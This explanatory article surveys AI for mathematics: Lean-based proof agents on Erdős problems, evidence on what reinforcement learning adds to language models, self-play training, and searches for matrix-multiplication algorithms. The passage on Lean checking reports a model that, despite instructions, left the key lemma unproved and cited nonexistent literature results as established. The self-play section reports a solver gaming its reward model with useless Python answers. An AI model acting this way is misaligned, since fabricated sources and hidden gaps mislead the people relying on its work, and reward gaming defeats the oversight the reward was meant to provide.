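After the main run, the team tried simpler systems on the same nine Erdős problems. The basic agent, which had no access to AlphaProof, solved all nine. AlphaProof alone, with about 64 processor-hours per problem, solved none. Agents that used smaller Gemini models instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved none, including one that could call AlphaProof.

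On this evidence, the agents needed a strong general language model but not AlphaProof. The full agent's additions made it two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on two of the harder problems, but it was only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialized trained systems toward simple loops around a general model.

The test has two limits. AlphaProof ran only as a tree search, without training on variants, which is its strongest method. Also, the full agent had already solved all nine problems, so the test could not show whether the simpler agents could solve problems that the full agent could not, or whether they would fail on others that it could solve.

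Lean's checking was important for all these agents because the language model often avoided the hard part of a proof. In failed attempts, it commonly moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, then left that lemma unproved, even when instructed not to. It also described unproved lemmas as established results from the literature when no such results existed, as Aletheia's underlying model had done. An expert would have to find these gaps in a prose proof, but in Lean each one leaves a visible "sorry".

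Lean cannot detect a badly stated problem, but the agent's proofs sometimes exposed one. On two Erdős problems, it found proofs that relied on an unintended interpretation of "density". People corrected the statements, and the agent solved the corrected versions as well.

Models still could not solve most Erdős problems. A later test by Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), *FrontierMath Erdős*, used 68 open problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them in Lean, and four other models solved none.

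### Aristotle: informal ideas, formal proofs

Aristotle, a system that the company Harmonic introduced in 2025, combines the two kinds of reasoning in another way. It has a language model trained for proof search in Lean, a Monte Carlo tree search, and a separate process that reasons in ordinary mathematical language. This informal process can plan an argument and suggest lemmas, which the formal part has to prove. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Other Lean systems have also improved quickly since AlphaProof, and two solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam.

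In research, people have often given Aristotle an argument that another model wrote. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto gave it an informal argument from GPT-5.2 Pro for Erdős problem 728. Aristotle produced a complete proof in Lean, and Boris Alexeev ran the program again to simplify it. The simplified proof was correct but hard for people to follow, so *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) restates it in ordinary mathematics, written with help from ChatGPT.

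This translation into Lean can also improve an argument. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and Aristotle formalized. The mathematicians noticed an error in the draft only after it had been formalized. A function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not always do so. They were puzzled because Lean had accepted the formal proof. When they translated that proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty function with one that worked, and they used Aristotle's version in their paper.

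Autoformalization has grown from single statements to whole papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that takes a research paper and a list of its main theorems, and writes complete Lean proofs of them. On two papers about Erdős problems, it formalized all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines of code. AlphaProof's training used machine translation only for the problems, but systems like this one can also turn the proofs in human papers into checked Lean examples, which have been much scarcer than ordinary written proofs.

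## Experiments on language models: what reinforcement learning adds

AlphaProof learned from human proofs before it began practicing, and general language models likewise start from human text. Reinforcement learning then raises their mathematics scores, often by a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

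### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how far a model could get without imitating worked solutions. It applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. It skipped the worked solutions because, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the ones people write often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn.

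Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. A program rewarded correct answers and the required layout, and GRPO converted the rewards into changes to the weights. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, up from 15.6% at the start of training. As training went on, the model wrote longer responses and reconsidered its reasoning more often, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded either behavior.

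Longer responses are weak evidence of better reasoning, because the training method can lengthen them without improving the reasoning. GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty than each token of a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that this bias can make wrong answers progressively longer.

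R1-Zero also had a great deal of human help. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Some of the web pages contained answers by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text. The company acknowledges that the text included many records of step-by-step reasoning. The practice questions included 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, each with a known answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

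Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge. To build a more readable model, DeepSeek had people and a language model rewrite some of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a more natural style, then fine-tuned the same base model on a few thousand such examples. That model scored 59.0% on the AIME before any reinforcement learning of its own. A model can learn how to lay out and check a long argument from a few thousand examples, but that is too few for it to learn much mathematics.

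### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers cannot tell from a score based on one attempt per problem whether a model has gained a new ability or become more reliable at something it could already do. They therefore use pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 10% of its attempts before training. After training, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

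| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

To measure pass@*k*, researchers make *n* attempts at a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one of them:

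$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 2 correct attempts out of 8, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when *k* was small. As *k* grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually moved ahead. On the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts per problem, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

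The next table follows one model as it trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The last two columns give its scores on 821 similar problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

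The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. The early loss is too small to mean much, since three other algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 after 150 steps. These results suggest that the decline comes mainly from long training on a small set of problems.

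Lucky guesses could also produce this pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read its solutions to the remaining problems that it rarely solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. They found the same crossover in programming, where guessing almost never works because a program has to pass a set of tests.

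Yue and colleagues connect the result to a difference between language models and AlphaGo Zero. Pretraining lets a language model find its first correct answers, but it also makes nearly all the model's attempts resemble what the base model would have written, and training can reinforce only what the model tries. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, and its search regularly found better moves than its network proposed.

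Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on solutions from its much larger R1, a process called distillation. The resulting model clearly outperformed its base model at every value of *k* in the test. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also distinguishes distillation and search, which give a model solutions it would not have produced, from ordinary reinforcement learning, which mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it could already reach.

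### Evidence of gains beyond the base model

Researchers at NVIDIA reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following tasks. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed however many attempts it made. The range of problems the model could solve grew least in mathematics, where the base model was already strong.

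Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how a model can gain abilities while its pass@256 falls. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts. If that is its true success rate, it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on the problem cannot raise pass@256. But that training still makes the model's responses more alike, which can remove the rare solutions it needs for other problems.

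They looked for both effects in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

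The team then trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so the team penalized every wrong attempt, even with no right one for comparison. This pushed the model away from approaches that didn't work, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A fuller version of the method, which concentrates training on the problems with the fewest successes, solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts. The base model solved 16, and a version trained with GRPO solved 14.

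However, these gains are small. On three larger tests, the new method's pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's. Chen and colleagues make a good case that a falling pass@256 does not rule out new abilities, but they offer little evidence that the model gained many.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* compares two ways of training the same partly pretrained model. Reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1 when the model had first imitated solutions to the practice questions, but it also improved pass@32 when the model skipped that step. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model has less left to discover once it has seen the solutions. But 32 attempts is a low limit, since many of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested needed more than that to catch up with the models trained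 by reinforcement learning.

Other work from 2026 found that reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable, with some real improvement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Even before that training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. In another run, 2,000 additional training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even on a score that gave less weight to the answer's format. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning changed which answers models gave but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

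### Why the results differ

The disagreement is partly due to differences in the tasks. A base model trained on millions of solved mathematics problems can already produce a correct solution to most exercises, so reinforcement learning adds little. It can add more on an unfamiliar puzzle, provided that the model sometimes solves it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes to get past the base model's limits by controlling the order of the problems.

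Longer training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve, so the number of training steps alone does not predict the result. Repeating a few thousand problems briefly improved pass@1 and then reduced the range of problems that models could solve. ProRL used longer training, but with many more kinds of task and measures to keep the model's responses varied.

The choice of *k* affects the conclusion most directly. A trained model may be ahead at 32 attempts and behind at 1,024. No value of *k* is a natural cutoff, because even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that their limits of 128 to 1,024 attempts are practical.

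Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability when a problem has many steps. Suppose an argument needs ten steps of a kind that a base model gets right 10% of the time, and training raises the rate to 90%. If errors are independent, the base model completes the argument once in 10 billion attempts and the trained model 35% of the time. Training has made a practically unsolvable problem solvable, even though the base model could already do each kind of step some of the time. Most of these experiments used short problems and models with at most 32 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the long arguments that the strongest systems now write.

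### Improvement from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward doesn't depend on whether their answers are correct. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models.

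Random rewards contain no mathematical information, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from them. The researchers think it improved because the update rule strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and its answers are more often correct when it does. Training with random rewards made this habit more common. Memorized test problems may also have contributed.

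*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports similarly large improvements after training on a single problem, and interprets them as evidence that base models already reason well. Chen and colleagues add that the checker rewards a model for putting its answer where the checker looks for it. When they accepted an answer that the model had marked as such anywhere in the response, the untrained model's scores rose on every test.

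A gain of a few points therefore does not show that a training method taught a model to reason. To support that conclusion, researchers need to compare the method with random rewards, give the untrained model a fair chance to present its answers, and repeat the experiment on a different family of models. Contest scores are also coarse, since one extra correct answer on the 30-problem AIME adds 3.3 points. R1-Zero's 62-point gain is much too large to be chance, but the base model may already have had most of the knowledge and used it badly.

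### A model that sets its own problems

R1-Zero still practiced on questions from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed those as well. One language model both invents and solves coding tasks, and the programming language Python checks the results. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might subtract the smallest number in a list from the largest, so that the input 3, 9, 4 gives 6. The model practices three skills:

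- It predicts the output from the program and the input.
- It finds an input that makes the program produce a given output. Any list with a range of 6 would count here.
- It writes a program from several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and Python tests the program on further pairs.

Before a task is accepted, Python runs its program to confirm that it works and gives the same output twice. The solver gets a reward for a correct answer. The problem-setter gets 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task that the solver completes in one of eight attempts gives the problem-setter a reward of 0.875. This formula favors hard but possible tasks, as the conjecturers' rewards do in Lean.

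Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on human-written mathematics and programming problems. Their main claim is that the system beat models trained on tens of thousands of human examples. Among models with 7 billion weights, the best Absolute Zero version averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, and the strongest rival trained on human-chosen problems averaged 48.6. But those two models had different starting points, so the table compares models with the same one.

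| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on human-chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Practice on self-made problems gave better results than rival training from one starting point, a model specialized in code, and worse results from the other two. The best rival from the code-specialized model had also practiced only on coding problems. In mathematics alone, the best Absolute Zero model of this size averaged 39.1, while the strongest rival that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B and practiced on human-chosen mathematics averaged 41.6. Still, it is impressive that practice on small programs raised the coding model's mathematics average by 15 points without any mathematics problems.

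Larger models gained more. A coding model with 3 billion weights improved by 5.7 points overall, and one with 14 billion improved by about 13. On tests resembling the practice tasks, the 3-billion model leveled off at around 200 training steps, while the 7-billion and 14-billion models were still improving.

Most of the 7.0-point gain came from practice in solving problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained plain Qwen2.5-7B only to solve problems, not to set them, it still gained 5.6 points and scored 45.4. Varied tasks mattered more than training the problem-setter. The problem-setter normally saw examples of its earlier tasks and had to write something different, and without those examples the score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. All the scores are based on a single answer per problem, so we cannot tell from them whether the trained models can solve problems that their base models could not.

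### When no program can check the answer

Absolute Zero depends on Python to determine what is correct. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ordinary requests, such as questions and writing tasks, for which no equivalent check exists. One copy of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes requests meant to be difficult, and another copy responds. A separate reward model, which its developers had trained on preferences between responses, scores the responses.

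The experiment involved no mathematics. After self-play, GPT-4o judged the model's responses better than the original model's in 40.6% of comparisons. An unchanged copy of the model would have won about a third of the time, with the rest split between ties and losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing collection of requests did about as well as self-play, at 40.9%. Self-play added a little when it started from the model already trained on that collection, raising the win rate to 43.1%.

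The game broke down in some early runs. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, and these answers earned high scores but weren't useful. Kuba and colleagues therefore had the original language model grade each exchange for clarity and usefulness, and added the grade to both players' rewards. In the run that started from the already trained model, self-play without this grade lowered the win rate to 40.0%. They report that with the grade, training could continue more or less indefinitely. That means the exchanges remained sensible, a weaker result than continued improvement. After 1,000 rounds, the problem-setter was asking for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 meters on the air in a scuba tank.

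*SPICE* (2025) addresses two other weaknesses of a closed loop. A model that writes both the questions and the answers can train on its own errors, and it struggles to write questions that are hard for a copy of itself with the same knowledge. In SPICE, the problem-setter draws its tasks from a large collection of documents. This produced better results in mathematics and general reasoning than self-play without documents, so human text remained useful even after pretraining.

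Loss of variety is a recurring problem in these systems, and *R-Diverse* (2026) is one attempt to prevent it. Bailey and colleagues include both Absolute Zero and Language Self-Play among the methods that reward a problem-setter according to the solver's success. That kind of reward failed in Bailey and colleagues' own runs in Lean, which were much longer. Absolute Zero's larger models had not plateaued when training stopped, but they might have done so with more training.

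The phrase "zero data" in the *Absolute Zero* title describes only the last stage of training. The table shows what people supplied to each system, including the data its base model was trained on.

| System | General text and worked examples | Practice problems | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books | Mostly exam, contest and programming questions from people | Answer keys and program tests |
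| Absolute Zero | The pretraining text of Qwen2.5 or Llama | The model's own, starting from one trivial program | Python |
| Language Self-Play | Llama's pretraining text and its later training on instructions | The model's own, following written directions | A reward model trained on preferences, plus a written grading scale |
| SPICE | A base model's pretraining text | The model's own, based on documents | Information in the documents |

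None of these systems comes close to AlphaZero's independence from human input, because they learned from general text and AlphaZero did not. Removing one human input also tended to increase reliance on another. Language Self-Play removed human requests but used a model of people's preferences to measure quality, and SPICE replaced human questions with human documents. Absolute Zero came closest to avoiding this exchange, because it could check what a program does by running it.

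## Algorithms and counterexamples found by search

Solving some mathematical problems means finding an object, such as a faster algorithm or a counterexample to a conjecture, instead of a proof. A program can usually check and score such an object, so these problems resemble games more closely than theorem proving does. Matrix multiplication is the most useful case for comparison, because researchers have used both systems trained from scratch and systems trained on human text to work on it.

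### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B*, we combine each row of *A* with each column of *B*. For 2-by-2 matrices, the top left entry of the product is $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, and the other three entries have the same form. Each entry takes two multiplications, which makes eight in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

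$$
\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} \\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}) \\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}) \\
m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
\end{aligned}
$$

The entries of the product are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_{11} &= m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7 & c_{12} &= m_3+m_5 \\
c_{21} &= m_2+m_4 & c_{22} &= m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6
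\end{aligned}
$$

For example, $m_3 + m_5$ equals $a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22}$. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct value of $c_{12}$.

The scheme uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, so it doesn't help when the entries are single numbers. It helps with large matrices because the formulas never swap the order of an *a* and a *b*, so they still hold when the entries are themselves matrices. We can split a 4-by-4 matrix into four 2-by-2 blocks, multiply the blocks using seven block products, and apply the scheme again to each product. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

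Each doubling of the size multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8. Multiplying two square matrices with $n = 2^k$ rows therefore takes $7^k = n^{\log_2 7}$ multiplications, or about $n^{2.81}$, instead of $n^3$. For 1,024 rows, that is 282 million instead of 1.07 billion. The extra additions don't change the exponent.

By the same reasoning, any scheme that multiplies *n*-by-*n* matrices with *R* multiplications gives an exponent of $\log_n R$. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest value that any method can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

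### AlphaTensor's one-player game

DeepMind turned the search for such schemes into a game called TensorGame (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*). The board is a three-dimensional grid of numbers called a tensor. Its three dimensions correspond to the entries of *A*, the entries of *B* and the entries of their product. A cell contains 1 if its entry of *A* times its entry of *B* is one of the terms added to give its entry of the product, and 0 otherwise. The board for 2-by-2 matrices has 4 × 4 × 4 cells, eight of which contain a 1.

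Each move is one multiplication. The player chooses a combination of *a*'s, a combination of *b*'s, and the entries of the result that will use their product. The program then subtracts the effect of this choice from the board. When every cell is zero, the moves form a correct algorithm. Clearing the eight 1s separately takes eight moves, but Strassen's scheme clears them in seven. The player loses one point per move, and a player who runs out of moves loses more points based on what is left on the board.

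AlphaTensor, the system that played this game, used AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. The main difficulty was the number of possible moves. In two-element arithmetic, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0, a move on the board for 4-by-4 matrices consists of three lists of 16 digits. That allows $2^{48}$ moves, about 280 trillion, so the network generated a sample of moves for the search to examine, as AlphaProof's network later did with proof steps.

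AlphaTensor also trained on 5 million worked examples generated by a program. Breaking a tensor into a few simple pieces is very hard, but adding up pieces is easy, so the program chose random pieces first and added them up to make each tensor. AlphaGeometry's training theorems were generated in a similar way. Fawzi and colleagues found that combining practice on the target tensors with imitation of the random examples worked much better than either did alone. People supplied the rules, the choice of matrix sizes, the scoring and a short list of permitted coefficients, but no text or existing multiplication schemes. Google DeepMind (2022) reports that the system rediscovered Strassen's method.

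AlphaTensor's best-known result was a scheme for multiplying 4-by-4 matrices in two-element arithmetic with 47 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from using Strassen's method twice. Applied recursively, the new scheme has an exponent of about 2.78. It does not carry over to ordinary numbers, because it can leave terms such as 2*ab*, which are zero only when 1 + 1 = 0. For the 4-by-4 case in ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 schemes, but they all used 49 multiplications. It did set records in ordinary arithmetic for other sizes, such as multiplying a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix with 76 multiplications instead of 80.

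Some of the records were short-lived. *Nature* published the paper on October 5, 2022, and by October 12 a post on the website MetaFilter, *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022), was discussing a response by the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer. They had found a way to multiply 5-by-5 matrices in two-element arithmetic with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor and three fewer than the earlier record. They had also found more 47-multiplication schemes for the 4-by-4 case.

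*Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) soon described a general method that uses no neural network. Suppose two products in a scheme share a factor, such as *L* × *R* and *L* × *S*. We can replace the first with *L* × (*R* + *S*), because subtracting *L* × *S* recovers the original. This "flip" leaves the number of multiplications unchanged, but after many flips two products may become similar enough to merge, which saves one multiplication. The method also improved the 5-by-5 record for ordinary numbers. AlphaTensor had shown that these old records could be beaten, but beating them evidently did not require a learned policy.

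### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use a language model trained on human text and code. The model's weights stay fixed while the system works on a problem. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores its output. The language model receives some earlier programs and writes a modified version, which the computer runs and scores. The better programs join the pool that supplies the model's next inputs, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

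According to *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026), FunSearch evolved a single function, while AlphaEvolve works on whole files of code, uses a stronger model and can improve several scores at once. FunSearch found larger cap sets than were previously known. A cap set is a set of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions in each direction. AlphaEvolve improved a construction for the 11-dimensional kissing problem, which is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one.

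In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers (which include the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. This was the first scheme to improve on Strassen's 49 for such matrices and still work recursively. The language model rewrote a numerical search program, which then found the 48 products. People again followed quickly. By June, *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025) cited their scheme, which also takes 48 multiplications but needs no complex numbers.

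AlphaTensor could use only the coefficients on its list, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it could not have produced a scheme with complex coefficients like AlphaEvolve's. Fawzi and colleagues name this list as a limitation of their method. AlphaEvolve's scheme therefore doesn't show that a text-trained system succeeded where AlphaTensor had failed.

### From 2.371 to 9/4

Small schemes are a poor way to lower the exponent. A 4-by-4 scheme with 48 multiplications gives 2.79. By 1990, researchers had already reached 2.376 by proving that very large schemes exist, without writing them out. The table shows how the upper bound fell.

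| Date | Upper bound on ω | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.808 | Strassen's seven products |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's laser method |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd's version of the laser method |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Further refinements |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Larger numerical optimization, with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

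The August result used program search to improve a bound within an existing theory. In the refined laser method, any valid solution to a certain optimization problem proves a bound on ω. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, reformulated the problem so that they could solve a version with 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. The optimizer they designed themselves lowered the bound by 0.000097, which was 60% of the final improvement. AlphaEvolve then rewrote the optimizer, running each version for about five hours on one graphics processor, and brought the total improvement to 0.000162. Dupont and colleagues wrote that larger improvements would probably require new mathematical ideas.

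OpenAI's preprints supplied such an idea within about two months. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces it back to a computation that Strassen studied in 1987. The computation has two parts that add their results into the same *q* outputs, and it takes only *q* + 1 multiplications if we allow an error that can be made as small as we like. If the two parts fitted together into a single matrix product, they would prove that

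$$\omega \le \frac{3\log(q+1)}{\log(2q)}$$

which is less than 2.322 when *q* = 3. They don't fit, because an index that labels rows in one part labels columns in the other. Strassen got around the mismatch by discarding some of the structure, which cost him the better bound and left him with 2.479.

OpenAI's proof contains a lemma that removes the mismatch. If we combine many copies of the computation, the parts can act as one large matrix product, with an overhead that becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Li points out that applying this lemma to Strassen's computation immediately gives a bound of 2.322, well below the record that decades of refinement had produced. Mathematicians had shown in 2015 that a broad class of laser methods, applied to the usual starting tensors, cannot prove any bound below 2.3078. That limit does not apply to arguments that use the lemma, although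 the lemma's proof is an unusual application of the laser method.

To reach 9/4, OpenAI applied the idea to the multiplication of polynomials. Its proof did not construct an algorithm, but people soon did. One explicit version is in Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and another is in Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Pass's basic step works as follows:

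1. The task is to multiply one polynomial *A* by each of *c* + 1 others, $P_1$ to $P_{c+1}$. Instead of doing so directly, form the *c* differences $P_j - zP_{j+1}$, where *z* is the variable, and multiply each of them by *A*.
2. Shift these products by increasing powers of *z* and add them. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves $AP_1 - z^cAP_{c+1}$.
3. If *c* is large enough, the two remaining terms do not overlap. We can read off $AP_1$ and use the differences to recover the other products one at a time.
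4. The gap between the two terms has room for part of one more product.

The step therefore gets *c* + 2 results, one of them partial, from *c* multiplications of slightly longer polynomials. Pass repeats it in many variables to build a scheme like Strassen's for very large blocks. For each *c*, this gives every exponent above

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{\log\left(1+\frac{3}{c-1}\right)}{\log\left(1+\frac{2}{c}\right)}$$

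At *c* = 10 the formula gives about 2.367, which is better than the August record. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the formula approaches 9/4. The algorithms are useless in practice because they save work only on enormous matrices.

### A theorem about every size

All of these results are upper bounds, and many researchers expected ω to be 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. An algorithm that beat 9/4 by a fixed margin could be used to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network, built to test whether all the words in a list are different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, and repeated compression would take them below it, so no such algorithm can exist.

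OpenAI also formalized the theorem in Lean for algorithms that only add, subtract and multiply. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems.

No search for schemes could have reached this conclusion, because the lower bound on the exponent has to exclude every faster algorithm for every size. A computer checks a scheme of fixed size by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the true product. This can prove that 47 or 48 multiplications are enough, but it can't rule out 46, and it proves nothing about larger matrices beyond what recursion implies.

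The theorem doesn't settle the small cases either. Maier reports that it gives a lower bound of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for *n*-by-*n* matrices. For *n* = 4, that means at least 12, far below the 48 multiplications in the best known method. Fawzi and colleagues noted that nobody knew the smallest possible number even for 3-by-3 matrices.

Examples found by search can still lead to a general theorem. AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. Its schemes for sizes 3 to 6 shared a pattern. Fawzi and colleagues extended the pattern to every size *n* and proved that it works with (*n* − 1)(*n* + 2)/2 multiplications. For large *n*, this is about half as many as earlier methods needed.

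Text-trained systems have therefore done better at matrix multiplication, but the comparison is not a controlled test of the two ways of learning. AlphaTensor dates from 2022 and trained for a week, with 64 processor cores updating the network and 1,600 processes playing the games. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October result came from an unnamed internal model. The model's size, its training data and the amount of computation it used are not public. Nobody has run AlphaTensor's method with the resources of 2026, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from human text and how much from four years of larger models and better training.

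AlphaTensor's only move was to subtract a piece from a tensor, so no amount of computation would have let it state a lemma or an argument about all algorithms. OpenAI's proof of the upper bound used concepts that Strassen had developed in the 1980s. To find that proof, a system trained from scratch would have needed a much richer set of moves and would then have had to invent those concepts or others as good.

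### Counterexamples from scratch

Two smaller projects used reinforcement learning from scratch on other problems. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Wagner used it to look for counterexamples to conjectures in graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some joined by edges. As Ju and Dong describe, Wagner wrote each graph as a string of 0s and 1s, one for each possible edge. A network that began with random weights generated many strings, and a program scored each graph by how close it came to violating a conjecture. The network then trained to imitate the highest-scoring strings. This cycle, called the cross-entropy method, does not use tree search or value estimates.

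One conjecture that Wagner tested states that for every connected graph with *n* ≥ 3 points,

$$\lambda + \mu \ge \sqrt{n-1} + 1$$

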